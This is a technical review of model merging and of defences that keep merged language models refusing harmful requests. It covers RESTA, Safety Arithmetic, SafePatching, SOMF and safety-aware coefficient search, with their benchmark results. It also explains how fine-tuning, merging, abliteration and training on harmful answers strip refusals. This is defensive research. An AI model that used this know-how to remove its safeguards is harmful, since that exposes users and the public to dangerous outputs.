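# Safety-Aware Model Merging with Harmful Data, Compared with Data-Free Methods

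## How merging can weaken refusals, and what harmful data can do about it

Model merging combines several language models into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that determine how a model continues a text. The source models must have the same architecture, and usually they are copies of one pretrained model that were fine-tuned, or trained further, for different purposes. One might answer medical questions well, another might write code, and a third might be a vendor's chat model, trained to refuse requests such as how to poison someone. A merge should combine these strengths, but the merged model can keep the medical and coding skills while losing some of the refusals. Since early 2024, researchers have proposed various defences against that loss. Some use harmful data, such as lists of dangerous questions, and others use only the weights of existing models.

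People merge models mostly because it needs no training and little compute. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana et al., 2024) introduces an open-source toolkit that can merge models on a laptop without a graphics processor, and it lists the drawbacks of the alternatives. A team that keeps one fine-tuned model per task has to store and serve every one of them. Further training on a new task can erase older abilities, and teaching a model to respond the way people want takes human preference data that most teams can't get. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) adds that a merged model needs no more resources to run than any one of its source models.

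The worked example from Goddard and colleagues merges Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Their best merge outscored both models on questions from the US medical licensing exam (39.2, against 38.4 for Meditron and 35.9 for the chat model) and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (48.0, against 33.1 for Meditron and 46.4 for the chat model). But all six benchmarks in the comparison measure utility, and none tests whether the merged model still refuses harmful requests.

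### Task vectors and the merging formula

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, take the weights of a fine-tuned model, subtract the weights of the pretrained model it started from, entry by entry, and call the difference a task vector, τ. It records what fine-tuning changed. To merge several models, one multiplies each task vector by a merging coefficient λ and adds the results to a base:

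$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

With a single task vector and λ = 1, the formula returns the fine-tuned model, and a smaller λ scales down the same change. Ilharco and colleagues choose λ by trying values on held-out data (examples not used in training).

Papers use "base" to mean different models. Ilharco and colleagues use the pretrained model, before any instruction or safety training. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, and Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, start from the aligned model, which has had refusal training. In these two papers, an expert's task vector is its difference from a model that already refuses, so the same λ can affect refusals quite differently under the two conventions.

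According to Song and Zheng, adding up weights can give a working model because models with a shared pretrained start tend to stay in one basin of the loss landscape, a region of weight space where the error stays low, so the points between them work too. They give a bound for the plain average of two models. Its loss exceeds the mean of the two parents' losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between them, where L measures how sharply the loss can curve. This bound doesn't guarantee that a merge keeps the safer parent's refusals. If one parent refuses nearly every unsafe request and the other hardly any, a merge that refuses about half of them still satisfies the bound.

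Three refinements of the basic sum are common. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIES, which sets the small entries of each task vector to zero, keeping only the largest 20% in its standard recipe. For each parameter, it then picks the sign with the greater total magnitude across the models and averages only the entries with that sign.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which sets a random fraction p of each task vector's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p). This rescaling keeps a layer's expected output unchanged. The resulting vectors can then be combined with any other merging method. Yu and colleagues found that p could reach 0.9 or even 0.99 with little loss of skill.

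SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) moves from one model's weights to the other's along an arc instead of a straight line, which keeps the weights from shrinking in magnitude as they do in straight averaging. It takes two models at a time, so merging more than two means repeating it pair by pair, as *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) explains. Practitioners often apply it to each layer separately, as in *SimMerge* (2026).

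The experts may be trained with LoRA (*LoRA*, 2021), which uses fewer resources than full fine-tuning because it freezes the pretrained weights and trains small low-rank matrices in each layer.

### Where refusals come from and how researchers measure them

Models are typically trained to refuse through additional fine-tuning. In the usual method, as Hammoud and colleagues describe it, developers collect unsafe prompts, pair each with a short apology and a refusal, and train the model on the pairs. Merging can dilute the resulting weight changes, just as it can dilute those from any other fine-tuning. Hammoud and colleagues found that common merging methods also pass a poorly aligned expert's failings on to the merged model.

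Researchers mostly measure how much refusal is left with a static test, which gives the model a fixed list of harmful prompts once and scores the answers. Hammoud and colleagues use 1,733 unsafe prompts from the public dataset BeaverTails and report the percentage of safe answers. Ma and colleagues use 400 from HarmBench, another public collection, and report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests that the model answers harmfully, so lower is better. They also run adaptive tests, in which the attacker changes the prompt in response to the model.

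There are thousands of answers to label, so a classifier called a judge model marks each one safe or unsafe. To check how reliable such judges are, Ma and colleagues labelled 100 answers themselves and compared their labels with those of two judges, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. The HarmBench classifier reached 0.78. Llama Guard 3, from a family of judges used in much of this literature, reached 0.42, and it flagged so many extra answers that its ASR was 10 to 40 points higher. Counting an answer as harmful only when both judges flagged it gave 0.66. A ten-point gap between two papers that used different judges may therefore be due to the judges rather than the models.

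A merged model can also have a low ASR because it has lost most of its abilities and either refuses everything or produces nothing usable. Ma and colleagues therefore report utility next to every safety figure. Testing only on harmful prompts also can't reveal over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests.

### A model with two parameters

Suppose a model has just two parameters. The first governs refusal, with higher values meaning more of it, and the second governs medical skill. The pretrained base is (0, 0). The aligned model's task vector is (2, 0). The domain expert's is (−1, 3), because its medical training raised the skill by 3 and, as a side effect, pushed refusal down by 1. Adding both at λ = 0.5 gives

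$$(0,0) + 0.5\,(2,0) + 0.5\,(-1,3) = (0.5,\ 1.5)$$

Refusal has fallen from 2 to 0.5. Most of that drop is plain dilution: halving the aligned vector removes 1, and the expert's negative entry removes only another 0.5. An expert with no effect on refusal whatsoever would still have cost half of it. (Had that harmless expert started from the aligned model, with the aligned model also serving as the base of the merge, it would have cost nothing. This is why the meaning of "base" matters.)

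The refinements don't reliably help. DARE leaves the result the same on average, because its rescaling preserves the expected sum. The midpoint of SLERP's arc from (2, 0) to (−1, 3) is roughly (0.86, 2.57), which keeps more of the skill but still loses more than half of the refusal. TIES at λ = 1, without the trimming step, gives the ideal (2, 3), but only because 2 is larger than 1 and TIES chooses signs by magnitude, not by importance for safety. If the expert's first entry were −3, TIES would choose the negative sign and the merged model would refuse less than the pretrained base.

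There are four more deliberate ways to protect the first coordinate.

**Choosing better coefficients.** With the aligned vector at λ = 1 and the expert's at 0.5, the merge is (1.5, 1.5), which has the same skill as before and three times the refusal. Coefficients of 1.5 and 1 would give (2, 3), raising both refusal and skill. This approach looks better in the toy example than it would in practice, because the toy aligned vector contains only refusal. A real one also contains the habits of a chat assistant, which a coefficient of 1.5 would exaggerate. We can use harmful data to choose the coefficients by testing each candidate merge on unsafe prompts and keeping the coefficients that preserve refusals without giving up too much skill.

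**Adding a safety vector.** This method repairs a model after merging has damaged it. It takes a difference between two sets of weights that captures refusal, here (2, 0), and adds 0.75 of it to the damaged merge, which changes from (0.5, 1.5) to (2, 1.5). It is hard to find a difference that contains refusal and little else. One option is to train a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtract the copy from the original. Ilharco and colleagues had already tried something close to this on GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards. They fine-tuned it on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the pretrained model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with hardly any damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments only reduced the share to 1.8%. Toxic comments are not the same as answers to dangerous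 questions, but the experiment shows that bad examples can be more useful than good ones for finding a direction in weight space.

**Masking the conflicting parameters.** Setting the expert's first entry to zero turns (−1, 3) into (0, 3), and adding both vectors at λ = 1 then gives (2, 3). A real model has several billion entries to choose from. Unsafe prompts paired with refusals can help choose which to zero, because they can be used to measure how strongly the probability of the correct refusal depends on each parameter.

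**Projecting the expert's vector off the refusal direction.** If u is a direction of length 1, projection replaces a vector v by v − (v·u)u, which removes its component along u. With u = (1, 0), the expert's (−1, 3) again becomes (0, 3), and at λ = 1 the merge is (2, 3). Projection gives the same result as masking here only because refusal lies exactly along one axis. If refusal lay along the diagonal (1, −1)/√2 instead, projection would turn (−1, 3) into (1, 1), and the expert would lose two thirds of its skill entry. Projection therefore removes little skill when skill and refusal occupy different directions, and much more when they overlap. Harmful data can supply u, for instance through the same copy trained on harmful answers.

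In each case, the data is used to identify which coordinate matters. In the example, this was the first coordinate by assumption, but real weights aren't labeled that way.

### Three kinds of harmful data

"Harmful data" covers three things that differ a good deal in what they allow and in how awkward they are to keep around.

Unsafe prompts without answers, together with a judge model, are enough to compare merges and therefore to choose λ. Such prompts are easy to find in public collections such as BeaverTails, but Hammoud and colleagues had an uncensored model write theirs, reasoning that aligned models may refuse to write them.

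Pairing unsafe prompts with refusals gives each prompt a target response. One can then calculate the probability that the merged model assigns to the refusal and adjust the merge to raise it. This probability is a finer signal than a judge's yes or no. The refusals are easy to obtain, since any aligned model will produce them on request. However, a merge tuned this way may refuse too readily unless the data also includes harmless prompts.

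Obtaining a safety vector by subtraction requires a model trained to comply with unsafe prompts, and training that model requires pairing the prompts with harmful answers. These pairs are also the most hazardous kind of harmful data to hold. The answers may themselves be dangerous, and the training produces a model that has learned to give more of them.

### What "data-free" means

In the general merging literature, a data-free method sets its coefficients without training examples. Song and Zheng apply the term to methods that derive a coefficient for each layer from statistics such as the size of the layer's entries, not to methods that need samples from every source model's training data. In work on safety, the term means that the user supplies no harmful examples and works only from existing model weights.

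Data-free methods can still depend on harmful data that someone else used to make the models. Subtracting a pretrained base from its aligned version requires no data from the user, but the vendor will typically have used unsafe prompts and refusals to make the aligned version. Ma and colleagues start with the aligned model and subtract a public abliterated version, whose refusal behaviour somebody removed by editing its weights. They need no harmful data and no newly trained unsafe model. However, whoever made the abliterated version first had to find the refusal behaviour, and if they used harmful prompts to do so, the method depends on harmful data indirectly. The user still avoids collecting or storing that data, but depends on someone having made an abliterated version of the model in question, and having made it well.

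Yadav and colleagues suggest fixed merging coefficients for people with no validation data, λ = 1 for TIES and 0.4 for plain task arithmetic, but they judged those settings by performance on ordinary tasks. Checking whether the merged model still refuses unsafe prompts requires testing it on them. If the user then chooses λ based on the results, the merge depends on harmful data after all.

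## Safety vectors made by training on harmful answers (early 2024)

Fine-tuning an aligned model on ordinary data can make it answer requests that it used to refuse. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) measured this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of the paper's harmful questions before fine-tuning on a set of coding exercises and 46.4% after. The paper's remedy, RESTA ("restoring safety through task arithmetic"), trains a second copy of the aligned model on harmful answers, reverses the sign of the resulting change in weights, and adds a scaled copy of the reversed change to the fine-tuned model.

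### RESTA

Bhardwaj and colleagues treat the fine-tuned model as the aligned model plus a useful change, τ_task, minus some unknown amount c of a safety vector, δ_safe. Adding the safety vector back with coefficient γ gives

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \tau_{\text{task}} - (c-\gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

If γ equals c, the damage cancels and only the new skill remains. Nobody knows c for a real model, so the paper uses γ = 0.5 throughout.

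The obvious candidate for δ_safe is the aligned model minus the same model before alignment, but that difference also contains the training for helpfulness. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore work backwards. They fine-tune the aligned model on harmful questions with harmful answers, which gives θ_harm, and define

$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{harm}} = -\tau_{\text{harm}}$$

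RESTA is based on the idea that training on harmful answers removes refusals but leaves the model about as helpful as before, so the difference between the models before and after this training should be mostly safety. In the usual merging formula, RESTA adds a harmful "expert" with a negative coefficient.

The questions come from CatQA, a set of 550 that Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote to cover 11 categories of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. To get harmful answers, they fine-tuned Llama 2 chat on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, which eroded its refusals enough that it answered many of the questions. They then picked 100 questions whose answers GPT-4 judged unsafe. The whole recipe needs only those 100 pairs and one extra training run. (They made one vector for models tuned with LoRA and another for fully fine-tuned models.)

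The tests used versions of Llama 2 chat fine-tuned for Chinese, Hindi, English, code and maths. For the models fine-tuned with LoRA, adding the safety vector cut the average share of unsafe answers on CatQA from 33.6% to 13.2%. Using DARE first, to drop a random 30% of the fine-tuned model's task vector, cut it slightly further, to 12.2%. DARE without the safety vector only cut it to 31.5%. With full fine-tuning, the safety vector cut the share from 22.2% to 4.7%, or to 4.3% with DARE. The LoRA model for code did worse than average. With both DARE and the safety vector, it still answered 20.2% of the questions unsafely, about nine times the rate of the original Llama 2 chat.

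CatQA also supplied the training questions, so the other three test sets are better evidence. Across them, the LoRA models' average rate of unsafe answers fell from 18.6% to 6.2%, and to 5.1% with DARE. For full fine-tuning, the paper's headline result is a drop from 9.2% to 1.5%, but two of the averages behind it don't match the individual results. Recomputing them gives a drop from 10.9% to 2.0%, or to 2.3% with DARE, so DARE didn't help there. The vector also worked partly in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, RESTA cut the LoRA models' unsafe answers from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original Llama 2 chat model.

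The loss in utility looked small. Scores on the experts' own tasks fell by a relative 2.4% with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning. None of the tests measured over-refusal.

These results all come from static tests of one 7-billion-parameter model. Later results were less favorable to RESTA. On a medical model, it reduced unsafe answers to one set of prompts but increased them on another (see "What the methods cost and which harms they cover"). It also became a baseline for newer methods such as SafeMERGE (see "Locating safety-critical parameters and layers (2025)").

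### Safety Arithmetic

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, also subtracted a harm vector but made it differently. They trained their harmful model on all of NicheHazardQA, about 388 questions with harmful answers. They then trimmed the harm vector using the method from TIES, keeping the largest 10% of its entries, and subtracted the result with a coefficient between 2 and 3. They chose 10% because MMLU scores fell markedly when they kept more.

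Their second step changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a prompt. For about 30 of the questions, they recorded the activations at the last token, once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one, and took the difference. The main direction of these differences is the steering vector. When the model runs, they add 0.12 times this vector at every layer and every token, then rescale the activations to their original length. This part of the defence isn't in the merged weights, so whoever runs the model has to apply it.

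On AdvBench, a public collection of about 500 harmful instructions, the two steps together cut ASR from 19.8% to 6.2% for Llama 2 chat and from 79.6% to 37.7% for WizardMath, a maths model. Steering alone left WizardMath's ASR at 79.6%, so the subtraction was needed to lower it. MMLU fell by 1.3 points on Llama 2 chat and 1.9 on Mistral's instruct model.

These rates are hard to compare with RESTA's. On a sample of the same AdvBench instructions, Bhardwaj and colleagues found only 1.5% unsafe answers from the unmodified Llama 2 chat, while Hazra and colleagues found 19.8%, even though both teams used GPT-4 as the judge. One likely cause is that Hazra and colleagues told the model to give only the answer, which discourages the explanations that usually come with a refusal.

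### SafePatching

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, set out to reduce harmful answers and over-refusal together. Their method, SafePatching, starts with 500 harmful questions that the model had answered under jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. From this one dataset they make two patches:

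1. For the safety patch, they train the aligned model by gradient ascent, which makes the harmful answers less likely instead of more likely. The patch is the resulting change in weights. They have to stop early (after 62 steps on Llama 2 chat), because too much of this training leaves a model that outputs blank space.
2. For the over-refusal patch, they train another copy in the normal direction, so that the harmful answers become more likely. This is the same kind of vector that RESTA subtracts, but here they add it in a small dose, because a model that answers anything also answers harmless questions that sound dangerous.
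3. They estimate how much each weight matters to each patch by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss and taking the size of the product. This approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.
4. They give priority to entries that are in the top 3% for safety but not in the top 2% for over-refusal. They then fill each patch up with randomly chosen entries until it has 30% of its original ones.
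5. They rescale what is left, as DARE does, and add both patches to the aligned model with separate coefficients, 1 for safety and 0.2 for over-refusal on Llama 2 chat.

Zhao and colleagues compared this method with ordinary ways of merging the same two patches. One of them, Fisher merging, weights each parameter by an estimate of its importance. The table shows the ASR on jailbroken questions that were not in the training data, and the share of harmless prompts the model refused.

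| Llama 2 chat with | ASR (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no patch | 21.0 | 6.2 |
| safety patch only | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| over-refusal patch only | 86.0 | 0 |
| both, plain averaging | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| both, task arithmetic | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| both, TIES | 11.0 | 6.9 |
| both, Fisher merging | 76.0 | 0 |
| both, SafePatching | 7.5 | 4.7 |

The refusal column pools two test sets, XSTest (250 harmless prompts) and OKTest (300), because the published figures for each are unreliable. Several percentages reported for one test are impossible with its number of prompts but possible with the other's, so the published columns were probably swapped in some rows. SafePatching's XSTest rate is 3.3% in the summary and 7.6% in the detailed results. The pooled column uses 7.6% because only that rate is possible with 250 prompts.

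Zhao and colleagues conclude that ordinary merging doesn't resolve the conflict between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The pooled results support this conclusion, but less strongly than their summary suggests. Plain task arithmetic matched SafePatching's attack success rate but refused 43 of the 550 harmless prompts, compared with 26 for SafePatching and 34 for the unpatched model. Fisher merging did badly because the over-refusal patch dominated the safety patch.

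SafePatching preserved Llama 2 chat's utility. The model's score on MT-Bench, which rates multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10, rose from 6.01 to 6.14. SafePatching also lowered both ASR and over-refusal on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, though unevenly. On Mistral, the average ASR on new questions fell from 69.5% to 15.5%, but one of the four attacks, AutoDAN, still succeeded 56% of the time. The coefficients don't transfer well between models. The safety patch needed a coefficient of 1 on three models and 0.01 on Gemma, and poorly chosen coefficients could make a model produce meaningless text.

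### Learning a mask over the experts' task vectors

So far each method has repaired one model at a time. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, also repaired merges of several experts. Their method, subspace-oriented model fusion (SOMF), takes the task vector of each expert relative to the aligned model and multiplies all of them, entry by entry, by one shared mask m. With task arithmetic as the merging method, the result is

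$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(m \odot \tau_i)$$

A weight returns to its value in the aligned model where the mask is 0 and keeps the experts' changes where the mask is 1. Yi and colleagues can let the mask take values in between or round it to 0 or 1.

They learn the mask by training. Each entry has an adjustable probability of being kept. At every step, they sample a mask, use it to build the merged model, and compare how likely that model is to give a safe and an unsafe answer to the same unsafe prompt. They then adjust the probabilities to make the safe answer relatively more likely, leaving the experts' weights fixed. The loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Sampling zeros and ones would normally block the gradient, so they use a smooth approximation of the sampling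 during training.

The mask is therefore trained on unsafe prompts, each paired with a safe and a harmful answer, from a different public preference dataset than the one originally used to align the model. The user still needs harmful answers, but doesn't have to create a model that gives them.

For the merging experiments, Yi and colleagues aligned WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, a model trained on data without refusals, and tuned copies of it with LoRA for Chinese, Hindi, English and maths. They left out the code expert because it interfered too much with the others. GPT-3.5 compared each model's answers with the unaligned original's. The safety score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so it runs from −100 to 100, and higher is safer.

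On CatQA, where the aligned model scored 76.2, the rounded mask raised task arithmetic from 56.9 to 81.7 and plain averaging from 38.5 to 82.6. On BeaverTails the gain was much smaller, from 34.1 to 37.7 for task arithmetic, which left it below the aligned model's 52.8. The effect on skills depended on the type of mask. With averaging, the score on the maths benchmark GSM8K fell from 11.3 to 8.2 under the rounded mask but rose to 11.8 under the continuous one.

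SOMF also did better than RESTA in most of the single-model comparisons. The paper appears to have swapped the two averages for the one exception, fully fine-tuned models on BeaverTails. The individual scores average 46.1 for RESTA and 44.4 for SOMF with the rounded mask.

### Can subtraction undo harmful training?

RESTA and Safety Arithmetic both assume that reversing harmful training restores safety and changes nothing else. This assumption holds only if the damage from ordinary fine-tuning lies along the same direction in weight space as the damage from harmful training. Bhardwaj and colleagues build this condition into their formula and support it only indirectly, by showing that the repair works.

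Hazra and colleagues ran a useful test of it. They subtracted the harm vector with and without trimming, and without any steering, from two aligned models and three fine-tuned ones. These are the ASRs on AdvBench, in percent:

| Model | Unmodified | Whole vector subtracted | Largest 10% subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat (aligned) | 19.8 | 21.7 | 12.9 |
| Mistral instruct (aligned) | 61.0 | 63.1 | 39.8 |
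| WizardMath (maths) | 79.6 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| LlamaMath (maths) | 56.7 | 36.0 | 20.0 |
| EvolCodeAlpaca (code) | 92.2 | 59.8 | 62.1 |

Subtracting the whole vector helped all three fine-tuned models, as expected from RESTA. It didn't help the aligned models, and on Mistral it slightly raised the ASR on all five of the paper's test sets. Mistral had plenty of room to improve, so this isn't a ceiling effect. Perhaps the many small entries encode something other than harmfulness, or perhaps multiplying every entry by 2 or 3 moves the weights too far.

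Subtracting the effect of harmful training is also likely to have side effects, because many harmful answers are also competent technical explanations. Suppose that in the earlier two-parameter example, harmful training therefore changes the weights by (−2, 0.4) instead of (−2, 0). Subtracting 0.75 of that change from the damaged merge (0.5, 1.5) gives (2, 1.2), which restores refusal to full strength but removes a fifth of the medical skill.

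Yi and colleagues found a much larger loss when they ran RESTA as a baseline on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning on maths raised its GSM8K score from 1.3 to 15.1, and RESTA then lowered it to 2.9. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests on the larger Llama 2, RESTA left the maths score intact (31.4 before, 31.8 after). Small models may have less room to keep skills and refusals apart, but results from two models aren't enough to establish this.

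Over-refusal is another likely side effect. In the SafePatching experiments, harmful training on its own removed every refusal of a harmless prompt, so it evidently weakens caution in general, and reversing it could make a model more cautious overall. When Zhao and colleagues ran RESTA with DARE on Llama 2 chat, the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 6% to 55%, and its average ASR on new questions rose from 21.0% to 35.5%. They first fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, which erodes safety by itself. This could explain the higher ASR, but it is a less plausible explanation for the extra refusals.

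The pattern didn't hold on other models. On Mistral, refusals of harmless prompts fell from about 10% to 2% under RESTA, and the MT-Bench score dropped from 6.49 to 3.38. On Gemma, these refusals barely changed. The Llama 3 results don't help settle the question, because RESTA's over-refusal and utility figures there are identical to those for Llama 2, which looks like a copying error. Hazra and colleagues saw over-refusal fall even on Llama 2 chat, from 17.8% to 8.7% on XSTest, but they had also trimmed the vector and added steering, so the result is weak evidence about plain subtraction.

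## Choosing merging coefficients with unsafe prompts and refusals (mid-2024)

RESTA, Safety Arithmetic, SafePatching and SOMF all need harmful answers. In a June 2024 preprint, Hammoud and colleagues used only unsafe prompts and refusals, and trained no new model. They treated refusing as one more skill, alongside biology or maths, and searched for merging coefficients that preserve all the skills together. Tools that choose coefficients from example questions and answers already existed, so most of the new work was making examples of refusal and adding them to the search.

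### How far one misaligned model spoils a merge

The paper, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", measures alignment as the percentage of safe answers to the BeaverTails prompts, as judged by Llama Guard 2. In the most striking case, a public merge of seven models scored 53.0, while the seven parents scored between 61.8 and 93.0. People had downloaded the merge more than 3,000 times by June 2024.

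That case doesn't quite fit the subtitle, because three of the seven parents scored about 62. The merge was also worse than every parent, so it can't have inherited all of its failings. The seven sets of weight changes presumably interfered with each other too.

The paper's own merges of two models are a cleaner test. Llama 3 8B Instruct scores 97.9 and OpenBioLLM, a biomedical expert, scores 48.3. An ordinary TIES merge of them scores 89.3, far above the halfway point of 73.1. Mistral 7B Instruct scores 91.5 and MAmmoTH, an expert in science and maths, scores 64.8. Their TIES merge scores 72.7, below the halfway point of 78.2. Merging with the weaker model therefore lowered the stronger model's score by 8.6 points in the first pair and 18.8 in the second. (Later tests by Ma and colleagues also suggest that the harm depends on the aligned model and on the skill merged; see "Adaptive tests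 and a data-free projection (2026)".) Hammoud and colleagues didn't merge a set of uniformly well-aligned models, so these results don't show how much merging itself reduces safety.

### Making the data

Hammoud and colleagues wrote the unsafe questions using Dolphin 2.9, an uncensored model that Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes built on Meta's Llama 3 8B (*Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b*). On the page for a larger version, *dolphin-2.9-llama3-70b*, Cognitive Computations says it filtered the training data to remove alignment and warns that the model will comply even with unethical requests.

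Hammoud and colleagues give Dolphin a list of 14 topics, from animal abuse to terrorism, and ask for a question, a refusal and a harmful answer, but they keep only the question. Anyone who copies their published prompt will therefore generate harmful answers that the method doesn't use.

Every model in the merging pool then answers each question. The researchers use Llama Guard 2 to find refusals among the answers and pick one at random as the target. If no model refuses, they drop the question. Because Llama Guard 2 classifies answers only as safe or unsafe, a harmless answer that isn't a refusal can also become a target.

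Each expert writes domain questions based on three sample questions, as if for a student preparing for an exam, and then answers them. The samples come from the benchmarks' validation sets, so the user still needs a few real questions to start. The procedure doesn't check whether the expert's answers are correct. In most experiments, each dataset has 1,000 pairs.

### Scoring a candidate merge

Hammoud and colleagues score each candidate merge with

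$$L_{\text{merge}} = L_{\text{safety}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{expert}}$$

L_safety is computed on the unsafe questions with refusals, and L_expert on the domain questions with the experts' answers. Both are based on cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of the target answer. The formula puts a minus sign in front of the cross-entropy, so a higher value is better, even though the paper calls it a loss. The factor α sets how much the domain answers count.

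Suppose merge A gives each token of a refusal a probability of 0.9 and each token of a domain answer 0.5, while merge B gives them 0.6 and 0.8. With α = 0.3, the paper's value, A scores higher (−0.31 against −0.58). With α = 1, B scores higher (−0.73 against −0.80) despite its weaker refusals.

This score comes from feeding the merged model the question with its target answer and reading off the probabilities, without generating any text.

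### Searching for the coefficients

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) introduced EvoMM, the more flexible of the two search methods, in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* and used it to combine a Japanese language model with maths models. They chose recipes by accuracy on the target task. Hammoud and colleagues replaced this criterion with L_merge.

EvoMM relies on an algorithm called CMA-ES. As *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024) describes it, CMA-ES draws candidates from a normal distribution and keeps adjusting the distribution to make good candidates more likely. For merging, this amounts to a simple loop:

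1. Draw a batch of settings at random. A setting consists of the merging coefficients plus any other numbers that the merging method needs, such as the share of entries that TIES keeps.
2. Build a merged model from each setting and calculate its score.
3. Shift and reshape the distribution towards the best settings, and draw again.

The paper uses small batches of 4 + ⌊3 log n⌋ candidates to choose n numbers, or six candidates when n is 2. The search needs no gradients, and one run took about 45 minutes on four A100 graphics processors (see "What the methods cost and which harms they cover").

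The alternative, LM-Cocktail, does no searching. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Cocktail*, designed it to restore general abilities that a model loses during fine-tuning. They measure each candidate model's cross-entropy on a few examples, often only five, and turn the results into weights with a softmax:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\mathcal{L}_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\mathcal{L}_j/\tau}}$$

Here 𝓛ᵢ is model i's cross-entropy, and τ (a "temperature", not a task vector) controls how sharply the weights favour the better models. The merge is the weighted average of the whole models. For safety, Hammoud and colleagues add the refusals to the examples. Their version of the formula has no temperature, which is the same as setting τ to 1 and keeps the weights close together. Cross-entropies of 1.0 and 1.2 give weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and even 1.0 and 2.0 give only 0.73 and 0.27. LM-Cocktail also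 scores the parents separately, so it doesn't measure how well the merge itself refuses.

### Results with two models

Hammoud and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the merging coefficients: EvoMM or LM-Cocktail with domain data only, the same methods with safety data added, and a grid search, which tries a short list of values and keeps the best. All figures are percentages.

| Merge | Mistral + MAmmoTH: alignment | Science and maths accuracy | Llama 3 + OpenBioLLM: alignment | Biology accuracy |
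|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned parent | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Expert parent | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| TIES, grid search | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| TIES, EvoMM, domain data | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| TIES, EvoMM, domain and safety data | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| DARE-TIES, grid search | 72.9 | 53.3 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| DARE-TIES, EvoMM, domain data | 60.6 | 51.7 | 80.1 | 73.8 |
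| DARE-TIES, EvoMM, domain and safety data | 78.3 | 54.0 | 96.1 | 73.8 |
| SLERP, grid search | 75.1 | 53.7 | 82.3 | 74.1 |
| SLERP, EvoMM, domain data | 71.9 | 52.9 | 86.0 | 74.2 |
| SLERP, EvoMM, domain and safety data | 77.6 | 54.0 | 90.7 | 74.2 |
| LM-Cocktail, domain data | 72.5 | 53.3 | 92.6 | 74.1 |
| LM-Cocktail, domain and safety data | 74.4 | 53.2 | 94.1 | 74.0 |

Safety data gave the highest alignment score with every merging method. When Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM were merged with TIES, the share of unsafe answers fell from 10.7% with grid search to 4.0% with safety data, and biology accuracy fell by only half a point. The best merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH was still much less safe than Mistral alone, answering 21.7% of the unsafe prompts unsafely, compared with 8.5%.

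The Llama 3 columns also suggest why safety improved with so little loss of accuracy. Across the eleven merges, biology accuracy stays between 73.2 and 74.2, while alignment ranges from 79.8 to 96.1. Because many settings are about equally good at biology, choosing by accuracy alone wouldn't favor the safer merges, but the search can also choose by how well they refuse unsafe prompts.

### Results with three models

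Hammoud and colleagues also merged Mistral, MAmmoTH and WizardMath, which scored 91.6, 65.0 and 80.0 for alignment. They measured accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, and WinoGrande, a test of common sense. They left SLERP out of this comparison because it can merge only two models.

| Merge | Alignment | ARC | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES, grid search | 76.5 | 59.2 | 74.8 |
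| TIES, EvoMM, domain data | 49.1 | 56.2 | 73.2 |
| TIES, EvoMM, domain and safety data | 76.6 | 59.6 | 75.2 |
| DARE-TIES, grid search | 72.8 | 59.4 | 74.6 |
| DARE-TIES, EvoMM, domain data | 48.3 | 57.0 | 74.0 |
| DARE-TIES, EvoMM, domain and safety data | 81.1 | 59.6 | 73.7 |
| LM-Cocktail, domain data | 62.3 | 58.0 | 73.6 |
| LM-Cocktail, domain and safety data | 65.3 | 58.3 | 74.1 |

Under TIES, using safety data improved on grid search by 0.1 points, well below the standard error of about one point for a score near 76 on 1,733 prompts. Under DARE-TIES, the gain was 8.3 points, but it looks large partly because grid search did badly there. The DARE-TIES merge made with safety data scored 4.6 points higher than the best merge made without it, which used TIES and scored 76.5.

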